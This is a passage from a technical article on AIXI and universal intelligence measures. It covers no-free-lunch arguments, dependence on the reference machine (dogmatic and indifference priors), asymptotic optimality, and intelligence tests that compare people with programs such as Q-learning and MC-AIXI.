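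He assumes that all machines with the same number of states have equal weight and that no machine ever returns to an earlier state. Every agent then gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. AIXI, a person and someone pressing buttons at random all score 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

To prove this, Hibbard takes any machine and changes only the reward it gives for one action in one state. The machine passes through that state at most once, so an agent behaves the same way with both versions until that reward arrives. Because both versions also have the same weight, each possible reward is equally likely at every step, whatever the agent has learned.

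Equal weights alone would not produce this result. For example, suppose a machine has one state and two buttons, each of which always gives the same reward, either 0 or 1. There are four such machines, all with equal weight. The table shows the total reward over ten steps for three agents that start with button A.

| Agent | Both buttons pay | Only A pays | Only B pays | Neither pays | Average per step |
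|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays after a reward, otherwise switches | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.725 |
| Always presses A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switches after a reward, otherwise stays | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.275 |

Learning is useful here because a button that has produced a reward once will produce one again. When the state never repeats, past rewards provide no information about later ones.

Hibbard defends his second assumption with the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the exact state of the universe never recurs. But the universe's rules can stay the same while its state changes. Equal weights don't reflect this, because a machine that follows one fixed rule gets the same weight as a machine whose rewards come from an arbitrary list.

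Hibbard concludes that a useful measure of intelligence has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past, not that all agents are equally intelligent. He says people make such predictions by noticing that a new situation resembles earlier ones. He suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting both a minimum and a maximum program length. This would make the environments more like the physical world, and might favour people.

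### Failure without any average

Some no-free-lunch results don't use weights. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) begins with an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of predicting the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by always writing the opposite of the method's prediction. The method is wrong at every step, but the sequence is computable, so another program can predict it perfectly. Putnam concluded that there is no cleverest learning machine, because for every machine there is another that can learn everything the first one can, as well as the sequence built from the first one's predictions.

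For example, one method predicts whichever symbol has been more common so far, and predicts 0 when there is a tie. Suppose each symbol is the opposite of the method's prediction. It first predicts 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second symbol is 0. This creates a tie, and the cycle repeats. The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which most people would soon recognise.

If a program could calculate a person's predictions, there would be a computable sequence that this person always predicts wrongly. MC-AIXI-CTW has the same weakness because it is a computable predictor. Solomonoff induction avoids this weakness because it is incomputable, and only sequences that no program can print can make it keep predicting wrongly.

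Belot also compares how common success and failure are. If success means making no mistakes after some point, any method succeeds on a countable set of sequences and fails on an uncountable set, which is too large to write as a list. This comparison treats all sequences alike, so someone who expects simple patterns need not conclude that failure is likely.

### Can anything justify the preference for simplicity?

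Wolpert argues that attempts to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Kolmogorov complexity, assume a particular prior and then show that some algorithms do better under it. Lattimore and Hutter agree that a preference for simplicity is still a bias towards certain problems, though they call it a universal bias. The disagreement is therefore about whether the assumption is reasonable.

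Wolpert thinks people rely on assumptions they have never written down. His example is cross-validation, a common way to choose between learning algorithms. It trains each algorithm on part of the data and picks the one that best predicts the rest. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that predicts it worst. On a uniform average, the two methods do equally well on unseen examples. Wolpert cannot imagine a scientist preferring anti-cross-validation, but he says nobody has formalised the assumption about the world that makes cross-validation better.

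He also answers the objection that the real distribution of problems is not uniform. If one algorithm beats another under some distributions, it does correspondingly worse under the others. In the three-point example, moving the two weights of 1/4 from 000 and 111 to 001 and 110 exactly reverses the results, so "change" is right 2/3 of the time.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to Wolpert's earlier demand that users of an algorithm show that the true distribution suits it. They think Wolpert must first justify the uniform distribution, which they consider far from neutral because it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In his 2020 chapter, Wolpert says that he does not advocate the uniform distribution and uses it only as a mathematical tool.

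It is also not obvious which possibilities one should treat equally. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a binary function on three points will be constant, and someone then picks at random from the two constant functions or the six others. This treats "constant" and "not constant" equally, but gives each constant function a weight of 1/4 and each of the others 1/12. Everitt and colleagues defend the universal distribution similarly. They assume that an unknown program generated the function and argue that it is then more natural to treat programs equally than to treat functions equally. Their argument makes the universal distribution a reasonable choice for someone who accepts that assumption, but it does not prove that our world follows that distribution.

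Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a more modest justification. They point out that many learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that contains the user's assumptions, such as a Bayesian learner's prior. One can then ask whether the algorithm uses its model well. A simple form of cross-validation does. With ten candidate algorithms and 1,000 examples, its expected error rate is at most about 5 percentage points above that of the best candidate trained on half the data. Under the same conditions, the error rate of anti-cross-validation approaches that of the worst candidate.

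Such guarantees usually concern the error rate on all examples, including those the learner has already seen. Wolpert objects that turning them into guarantees about unseen examples requires an assumption about the distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the error rates on all examples and on unseen examples are often nearly the same in practice.

AIXI has a justification of this modest kind because it makes the best possible use of the universal prior, but the prior itself still needs support. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this problem to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that logic cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from past experience already assumes it. Anyone who trusts simple theories because they have worked well before faces the same difficulty.

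The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks Hume was wrong to suppose that all learning depends on one general assumption about nature. Each inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can use different ones. On this view, a card player can assume that the deck has 52 cards without assuming anything about the simplicity of the universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald favour this local view, although they admit that each local assumption needs a justification too. If they are right, AIXI's single assumption about all environments is not necessary for learning, but it may still be useful when nothing more specific is known.

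Hibbard also questions whether a good reason to expect simple explanations is a good reason to base most of a test score on simple environments. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between answers, and programs are possible answers in Solomonoff induction, but in the intelligence measure they are the questions an agent has to face. Longer programs can be harder questions, so one could argue that they deserve more weight. Hibbard adds that the weights cannot keep rising with complexity. If there are infinitely many environments and their total weight is finite, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

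### What this means for a universal learner and a person

The no-free-lunch theorems do not support the claim that people beat AIXI. The two perform equally well when performance is averaged uniformly over all environments, and neither human experience nor AIXI's preference for simplicity helps. Any argument that people have an advantage must therefore rely on a particular set of environments that favors people.

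Under the universal prior, AIXI has the highest average reward by definition. But the results on simplicity compare learners with random guessing, so they don't show how much better AIXI does than a person. People who also expect simple patterns would share some of the gain over random guessing. In the example with unequal weights, a person and a universal learner who both predict "the same again" would be right equally often.

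When a class of functions is as narrow as 001 and 110, a person who knows the class starts with an advantage over a universal learner, but the learner can catch up if the game continues with new functions from the same class.

Wolpert notes that the theorem also applies to this kind of learning from earlier problems. If all possible series of rounds are equally likely, the earlier rounds give no information about the next one. The universal learner can catch up only if it expects later rounds to resemble earlier ones. A person who knows the class from past experience relies on the same expectation.

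## Does the ranking depend on the choice of programming language?

Each reference machine defines its own version of the universal intelligence measure and its own AIXI, which comes first on that version. The proof does not cover how that AIXI would score if the measure used another machine. In their paper on universal priors, Leike and Hutter show that it can come close to last. They also show that any computable policy, including one that imitates a person, comes close to first if the measure uses a machine suited to that policy.

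### Why a bad language does more harm to agents than to predictors

The invariance theorem implies that changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss. A predictor receives the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, so the data will contradict a false hypothesis to which its programming language gives a high prior probability.

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI's estimate of its own future reward becomes accurate over time, but its estimates for actions it avoids may stay wrong. If it wrongly believes that a button is harmful, it may never press the button and so never discover the mistake.

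### The dogmatic prior

Consider a game in which button A always pays 0.4 and button B always pays 1. Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI press A for ever. Call this habit π. They start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν gives zero reward for ever, which they call "hell". The new mixture is

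$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where ε is a small number that one can choose freely. Since ξ gives every computable environment some weight, so does ξ′, which makes it a universal mixture too.

With ε = 0.1, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of ν. When the agent presses A, ν and ξ assign the same probability to the result, so the odds are still 10 to 1 after a million presses. Pressing B leads to no reward under ν and to an average of at most 1 per step under ξ. The agent therefore expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from B, while it has learned from experience to expect 0.4 from A. Pressing B once would refute ν, but the agent never does so. Most people would probably try B within a few rounds.

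The same change of prior would hardly affect a predictor. ξ′ assigns any data at least a twentieth of the probability that ξ does, so the predictor would lose at most 4.3 extra bits in total.

The construction works for any computable policy, as long as the agent expects a reward of more than ε from following it. If it expects less, it has little to lose by deviating and may do so. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy predicts every third bit correctly. AIXI with the dogmatic prior is therefore right a third of the time, while someone who tosses a coin is right half the time. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this trap, because it loses nothing by deviating when it expects the policy to get the next bit wrong.

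*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof that does not use ν, which might seem odd as an environment because it contains a whole universal mixture. The proof pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically until the agent departs from π and then becomes hell, and it gives the twin far more weight. The standard weights 2^(−K) do not prevent the problem either, because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, one can choose the reference machine so that the standard prior is itself dogmatic.

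### The indifference prior

A second construction, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent that lives for exactly m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter's machine matches each step to one of the first m bits of every program. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before it runs the rest of the program.

The prior treats program bits as fair coin tosses, so each switch is on half the time. Whatever the agent does, the rest of the program is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1. All policies therefore have the same expected reward. This version of the measure gives AIXI, a person and someone pressing keys at random the same score, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

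This machine is unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The tie may also not hold if the agent lives longer. Leike and Hutter point out a similar gap in the guarantee for Solomonoff induction, which is uninformative about the first m predictions if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits.

### A first move that fixes the score

Leike and Hutter also describe an environment ν in which only the first action matters. Action α leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever, and action β leads to hell. They mix it with an ordinary universal mixture:

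$$\xi'=0.999\,\nu+0.001\,\xi.$$

Let V be a policy's score under ξ, which always lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the policy always starts with α, its new score is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × V, which is above 0.999. If it always starts with β, its new score is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × V, which is below 0.001. Any policy that always starts with α therefore ranks above any policy that always starts with β, however well either one plays afterwards.

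Now let β be the first action that some ordinary AIXI takes. That AIXI scores below 0.001, and a person who starts with α scores above 0.999. An AIXI that used the new prior would also start with α and would rank first again, so the example does not contradict the theorem about AIXI's score.

### A language that puts a person near the top

More generally, any computable policy can score within any chosen margin of the maximum if the measure uses a dogmatic prior built around that policy with a small enough ε. AIXI with this prior copies the policy for as long as rewards still matter much, so the two have nearly the same score, and AIXI's score is the highest possible on the measure that uses its own prior. This holds for a program that imitates a person and for a policy of doing nothing.

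If the agent's lifetime is fixed, then for every policy, computable or not, there is a universal prior under which AIXI does exactly what that policy would do. The result would therefore apply to people even if no program could imitate them forever.

One can also fix the measure first and look for an AIXI that does badly on it. An agent that always tries to minimise its reward gets the lowest possible score. No program can run this agent, but a table could in principle store its first moves, and discounting makes the later ones unimportant. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the 90th step carries less than 1% of the total weight. A dogmatic prior built around such a table produces an AIXI that scores close to the minimum. A person who tried to do well would probably beat it.

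Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, though they say it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

### Why Pareto optimality does not help

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal* whichever universal prior, and therefore whichever programming language, it uses, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments, so this property gives AIXI no advantage over other policies.

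Every policy π is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A rival that does better than π somewhere must choose a different action from π after some history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives full reward forever if the agent takes π's action and no reward otherwise. The rival therefore does worse than π in that environment. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only a finite history and one action.

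For example, suppose one player always presses A, and another switches to B whenever A gives no reward. An environment could withhold the first reward, then give rewards forever if the next press is A and never if it is B. The player who always presses A does better in that environment. Pareto optimality therefore cannot rank AIXI above a person, or a person above someone who never presses a key.

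### Requiring short translations between machines

One reply is to accept only machines similar to some ordinary machine U, meaning that a short translation program lets each machine run the other's programs. Leike and Hutter give upper limits on the length of these translation programs for their two bad machines.

| Bad machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
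| Indifferent, for a lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic, for policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

Limiting these translation lengths would exclude some bad machines. An indifferent machine for a lifetime of a million steps has no program shorter than a million bits, so it needs a very long translation to run U's short programs. For a machine that favours one adult's behaviour, the translation in the table includes a complete description of that behaviour, whose length, K(π), may be enormous.

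The limit is much less useful in simple environments. "Always press A" takes very few bits to describe, and with ε = 0.1 the translation in the other direction takes only 4 bits. An indifferent machine for a 20-step game needs 20 bits. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of U.

### The search for a natural machine

Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing U. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, he imagines feeding random bits to a computer until they make it imitate another computer, which then receives random bits itself, and so on. Computers that are easy to imitate should turn up often. If the share of time spent on each computer approached a fixed value, these values would be natural weights for the computers.

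Müller proves that they do not settle, because the process drifts away instead of repeatedly returning to the same computers. They can settle if one allows only certain sets of computers. But one can transform any such set into another that works just as well, so this does not identify a natural set either.

Legg and Veness suggested the more modest condition that an agent acting at random should score 1/2 under the chosen prior. This condition does not exclude the heaven-and-hell mixture. With two buttons, an agent that picks its first button at random reaches heaven half the time, so its score is within 0.0005 of 1/2.

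### Making the agent explore

Another reply is to keep the prior and make the agent explore more. One can then ask whether the agent eventually does as well as the best policy in every computable environment, a standard that does not depend on a reference machine. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this standard. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between its expected reward and the best possible shrinks to zero. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over time shrinks to zero, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

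Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can meet the strong version. In their example, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. An agent that becomes optimal in this world must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second world is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" (six in a row, with a discount factor of 0.95) unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it gets at most 1/2 per step when it could average at least 3/4, and a person who had given up on "down" would miss the reward too.

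Agents that make some random choices can do better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, review three of them:

- The Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. It meets the weak standard.
- BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and this threshold falls over time. It also meets the weak standard.
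- Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. It meets the strong standard if it discounts future rewards by a constant factor.

In the dogmatic two-button game, the Thompson sampling agent would initially draw an environment from ξ instead of ν about once in 11 draws. The first time such a draw led it to press B, the reward would rule out ν.

None of this gives people an advantage over a universal learner. According to *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. If a program can imitate a person, that person isn't strongly asymptotically optimal in all of them either. Neither is AIXI, although Inq, an incomputable agent, is.

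### The danger of traps

An agent can pass these tests and still do terribly. If it enters a trap it can't escape, no policy could do better from there, so its gap to the best policy is zero. Even an agent that destroys itself on the first step, and earns nothing afterwards, counts as strongly asymptotically optimal.

Cohen and colleagues prove that exploration on this scale is dangerous to the agent. They assume that the agent cannot find a way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or eventually become unable to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it cannot destroy itself, which they call incapacitated. This happens because any untested course of action might lead to a higher reward,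 so the agent has to keep trying everything.

A person who never jumps off a cliff to see what happens is not asymptotically optimal, but is better off. *AIXIjs* (2017) likewise concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure in general environments. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the Mentee agent proposed by Cohen and colleagues relies on a mentor, and it has a similar long-run guarantee. Mentee asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

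### Environments without permanent mistakes

Restricting the class of environments can remove both the traps and the lasting effect of a bad prior. In a *Markov decision process*, the agent sees the current state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the chosen action. The process is *ergodic* if the agent can reach any state from any other. An agent in an ergodic process can recover from any mistake, so there is no inescapable hell.

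Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's theorem about an agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all ergodic Markov decision processes. The agent's performance approaches that of the best policy even if the prior is badly biased, as long as its effective horizon grows without limit. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the weight in the agent's plans. With a constant discount factor of 0.95, the next 59 steps always carry about 95% of the weight, so the horizon does not grow and the theorem does not apply.

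The two-button game shows why the horizon matters. Suppose the agent knows that A pays 0.4, and its prior gives a probability of 0.999 to "B pays nothing" and 0.001 to "B pays 1". Trying B once costs 0.4 under the first hypothesis. Under the second, it brings an extra 0.6 on this step and on every later one. If n steps remain and all count equally, trying B is worthwhile when

$$0.001\times0.6\times n\;>\;0.999\times0.4,$$

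which means when n is greater than 666. With a discount factor of 0.95, the whole future counts for only as much as 20 undiscounted steps, so the agent never tries B. If its horizon keeps growing, it eventually does. A stronger bias only delays this, but the delay can be long. If the language made the hypothesis "B pays 1" ten bits longer, the agent would need a horizon about a thousand times as long.

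Experiments with people are usually too short for such a guarantee to help. In a game of 100 rounds, this agent always presses A and earns 40. A person who tries B in the second round earns 99.4 if B gives 1 each round, and 39.6 if B gives nothing and the person returns to A. The agent still has the higher average under its own prior, 40 compared with about 39.7, because that prior gives far more weight to the case where B gives nothing.

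### A universal agent that keeps exploring

Kim and Lee add a new agent, AIQI, which does not model its environment. For each possible action, it uses universal induction to predict how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but it occasionally picks one at random, however long it has been running.

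In the long run, AIQI provably comes within any chosen margin of the best policy if its hypotheses include the true probabilities of its own future rewards. This condition is hard to meet because those rewards depend on AIQI's own predictions. In theory, an idealised device called a reflective oracle can satisfy it. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee a margin below 1/4 in every computable environment.

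For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the proof allows at most one random action in 2,000. With two buttons, AIQI would then try the neglected one about once in 4,000 steps. These trials eventually expose a false belief about a harmless button. If the neglected button is fatal, AIQI has about an 8% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

AIQI can also fail to learn from watching others, in a case where AIXI would succeed. Kim and Lee prove this with a game in which pressing button 1 throughout a round earns 1 at the end. Starting with button 1 and then pressing anything else earns nothing, and starting with another button earns a small sure reward, say 0.2. Suppose AIQI watches a player who always starts with button 1 but keeps pressing it to the end in only one round in ten. AIQI learns that starting with button 1 earns 0.1 on average, so it prefers the sure 0.2. AIXI would learn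 the rules from the same record and press button 1 throughout.

Kim and Lee also tested a computable version of AIQI against MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Given the same computing time, their program earned more reward in all three games. It needs much less time per move because it does not search through possible futures, and it played 100,000 steps per game while MC-AIXI-CTW played 10,000. With far more computing time, MC-AIXI-CTW can play these games optimally.

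## Results when people and learning programs took the same simple tests

Kim and Lee compared their agent only with another program. Comparing an agent with people requires a task that both can attempt and that doesn't depend on what people learn at school. Since the late 1990s, several researchers have tried to design such tasks using Kolmogorov complexity.

### Letter sequences graded by complexity

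Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test in 1998. As in many IQ tests, the test-taker sees the start of a letter sequence and has to continue it, but the difficulty of each sequence is calculated. This difficulty, h, is the sequence's complexity under Levin's Kt, which counts running time as well as program length. The table shows three examples from *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), with a rule that leads to each answer added in the last column.

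| Level | Sequence | Answer | A rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m | Move three letters forward each time |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | Alternate between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d | Join the blocks c a b, d b c c and e c d d d |

The score of a test-taker π is

$$I(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}h^{e}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Hit}(\pi,x_{i,h}),$$

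where N is the number of sequences at each level, and Hit is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The examiner chooses the exponent e. With e = 1, level 14 counts twice as much as level 7. Legg and Hutter's weights would give an environment seven bits more complex only 1/128 of the weight.

Many continuations fit any short sequence, so the designers kept only sequences for which no rival pattern was nearly as simple, as Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. This also makes the right answer depend less on the reference machine.

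When people took the test, their share of right answers fell as the level rose from 7 to 14. Their scores also correlated with their results on an ordinary IQ test.

A program that always found the explanation with the lowest Kt on the same machine would get every answer right, because the answer key comes from that explanation. A person's mistakes therefore show how far that person falls short of one form of universal induction. But this comparison ignores how much computation the search requires. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that the C-test's designers had to run over two trillion programs to compute the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

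Hernández-Orallo had planned to give the C-test to machines too. Then in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do well on IQ tests. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) explains that most of the questions came in a few standard formats, such as inserting a missing number, and that the program relied on these formats. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of a program's ability outside it.

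A program closer to universal induction has also beaten the average person at number sequences. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* describes a system that looks for simple explanations, but only among calculations that a model of limited human thinking could carry out. It solved 28 of the 38 number sequences in the IST intelligence test, while the mathematical packages Maple and Mathematica solved 9 each and WolframAlpha solved 12. Because the test was designed for people and the system's limits imitate human thinking, the result may owe as much to human-like assumptions as to the preference for simplicity. The system also only makes predictions, and never has to choose an action that affects what it learns.

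### Turning the universal measure into a usable test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, started from Legg and Hutter's measure to test choices as well as predictions. They wanted a test for people, animals and machines of any speed and ability. It would be an *anytime* test, meaning that the examiner could stop it at any time and still get a score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

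Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score exactly, and estimating it from environments sampled according to their weights causes problems too. An environment with a complexity of one bit would come up half the time, and many others would give every agent the same reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made several changes:

- Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced, which means that an agent acting at random averages zero. The score is the average reward per step.
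- The agent can always influence its later rewards. A mistake may shut it out of part of the environment for good, but it cannot end up in a heaven or hell where its actions no longer matter. This excludes the hell that makes a dogmatic prior so harmful.
- A computable measure of complexity replaces K.
- The test adjusts the complexity of the environments to the agent's level. Complex environments therefore count for more than they do in Legg and Hutter's measure.
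- Two of the four versions of the test take the agent's speed into account.

The theory did not specify which environments to use. Hernández-Orallo proposed a class in which the player moves between cells whose connections follow no particular layout. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain that the project avoided an ordinary two-dimensional grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction that would help them there, and a programmer could give a machine a similar advantage. The design therefore makes less useful some of the expectations about space that, according to Chollet, help people learn quickly.

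### Twenty people and Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of this test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning program. Their version did not adapt to the player or take speed into account. The people were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

Two other figures, Good and Evil, move between the cells at the same time as the player. The player gets a positive reward for sharing a cell with Good and a negative reward for sharing one with Evil. Both figures repeat the same hidden list of actions. For example, the list 2, 0, 1 means "take action 2, stay, take action 1". The same action can lead to different places from different cells, so the two figures can take different routes. The player sees where everyone is but has to work out which figure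 is Good. Both figures appeared on the screen as neutral symbols, since a symbol such as a skull would have given people a hint.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues generated 20 tests and gave each one to a different person and to Q-learning. Each test consisted of seven exercises, with three to nine cells. The smallest exercise lasted 20 steps and the largest 80. All seven together took 350 steps, or about 23 minutes at the four seconds per move that the researchers allowed for. On average, the hidden list had as many actions as the exercise had cells.

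Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here the situation is the list of who is in which cell. The researchers set α to 0.05, so each update moves an entry 5% of the way towards the new estimate, and γ to 0.35, so a reward one step later counts for about a third as much. Q-learning doesn't compare explanations or prefer simple ones, so its results are not evidence about AIXI.

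| | Q-learning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward per step | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −.444 | −.257 |

The means for Q-learning and people did not differ significantly (P = .506). If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. The number of cells made no significant difference either (P = .877).

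The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference between people and Q-learning, so it does not show that they are equally good. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning. Both means were near 0.25, so either could be better by a fifth.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured complexity by compressing the hidden list with a standard file compression method and counting the remaining characters. Complexity correlated significantly with reward for both Q-learning and people, but it accounted for only about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's rewards and 7% in people's. When they analyzed each number of cells separately, the correlation was significant all seven times for Q-learning but only twice for people.

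### Possible reasons for the similar scores

The researchers tuned Q-learning before the test, which gave it an advantage over the people, who had no practice. They tried 400 combinations of α and γ, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps in random environments of this kind, for a total of four billion steps. But only the two chosen values carried over to the test, and a choice among 400 combinations conveys less than nine bits of information. The tuning sessions were also much longer than the exercises, so the best settings for the sessions may not have been the best for the exercises.

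People had a different advantage because they remembered earlier exercises, while Q-learning started each one from nothing. Someone who noticed in the first exercise that the figures repeat their moves could look for this in the second. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that this memory may be why complexity affected people less than it affected Q-learning.

The exercises may also have been too short for either the people or the program to learn much. In a companion study without people, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, 2011) let Q-learning play for 10,000 steps. In one environment with eight cells, its average reward rose to about 0.63, compared with about 0.5 for a simple rule that follows Good whenever it is in a neighbouring cell and about 0.83 for an oracle that knows Good's next move. Over 200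 environments, Q-learning also overtook the simple rule, though it took longer with nine cells than with three.

A person would need about 11 hours to play 10,000 steps, and nobody has tested how much people would improve. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt that people would cope well with larger versions of the game, since the participants found some of the patterns very difficult. They think longer exercises might only increase Q-learning's lead. However, Q-learning's table records where the figures are but not how far they have got through the hidden list. If the same positions occur at two points in the list, Good may move differently each time. A person who had worked out the list could tell the two cases apart, but Q-learning cannot.

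The hidden lists were random, and Legg and Veness suspect that algorithms are better suited than people to such patterns. In other experiments, people quickly learned rules that had more structure, such as repeating every number in a list.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not conclude that people and Q-learning are equally intelligent. They wrote that they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that the test was probably not general enough. They mainly blamed the distribution of environments. A universal distribution makes very simple patterns likely, and in their view it leaves almost no room for rich interaction, even in complex environments. In this version of the test, Good and Evil never react to the player. Their later paper adds that the environments had no noise and few enough states for Q-learning to list them, and that people could not build on earlier exercises, as they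 usually can in life. Some of the same researchers later proposed other distributions.

This reasoning assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, so a test that doesn't show this must be faulty. That is a reasonable way to check a test of intelligence, but if researchers change a test until people win, the result is no longer independent evidence that people are better. The 2011 result still shows, more narrowly, that neither people nor Q-learning had a clear lead in this kind of environment. Someone who thinks that people's speed comes from familiar objects and spaces would have expected this, because the designers had removed both.

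Hernández-Orallo later pointed out that a complex environment can still be easy. If the hidden list is long and irregular but brings Good back to the same cell every few steps, a player can do well by waiting there. He proposed measuring difficulty by the length of the shortest policy that does well enough. This measure agrees with the complexity of the environment in the C-test, because the program that generates a sequence is also the solution, but the two can differ in the game with Good and Evil. That may help explain why complexity accounted for so little of the variation in rewards.

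### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness kept closer to the original measure. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, uses random programs as environments. An agent plays in each of N environments p₁ to p_N, and its score is the plain average of its results:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}.$$

The formula needs neither weights nor K, because random sampling already favours short programs.

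The programs are written in BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol. At each step the program reads the agent's latest actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

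They tested six agents. With 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which chooses every action at random.
2. Freq, which usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), the basic form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), which also gives earlier actions some of the credit for a reward.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
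6. MC-AIXI, the approximation to AIXI by Veness and colleagues.

All the learning agents scored lower with fewer steps. MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, while the others stayed in the same order. Legg and Veness think that MC-AIXI's detailed model of the environment takes longer to learn, and their first attempts to make it do equally well on short runs failed. Giving it more time to plan raised its score. Using more than about eight bits of recent history seemed to make no difference, although the measurements were too imprecise to be sure.

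### Replications and actual scores

Legg and Veness show their scores only in charts. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated their tests with new random programs and reported the scores as numbers. The scores of Freq and the three forms of Q-learning were within 1.4 points of the originals. MC-AIXI's best score was 3.5 points higher than the original at 1,000 steps and 4.3 points lower at 100,000 steps. Vadinský did not know the original settings. The agents still ranked in the same order by their highest scores.

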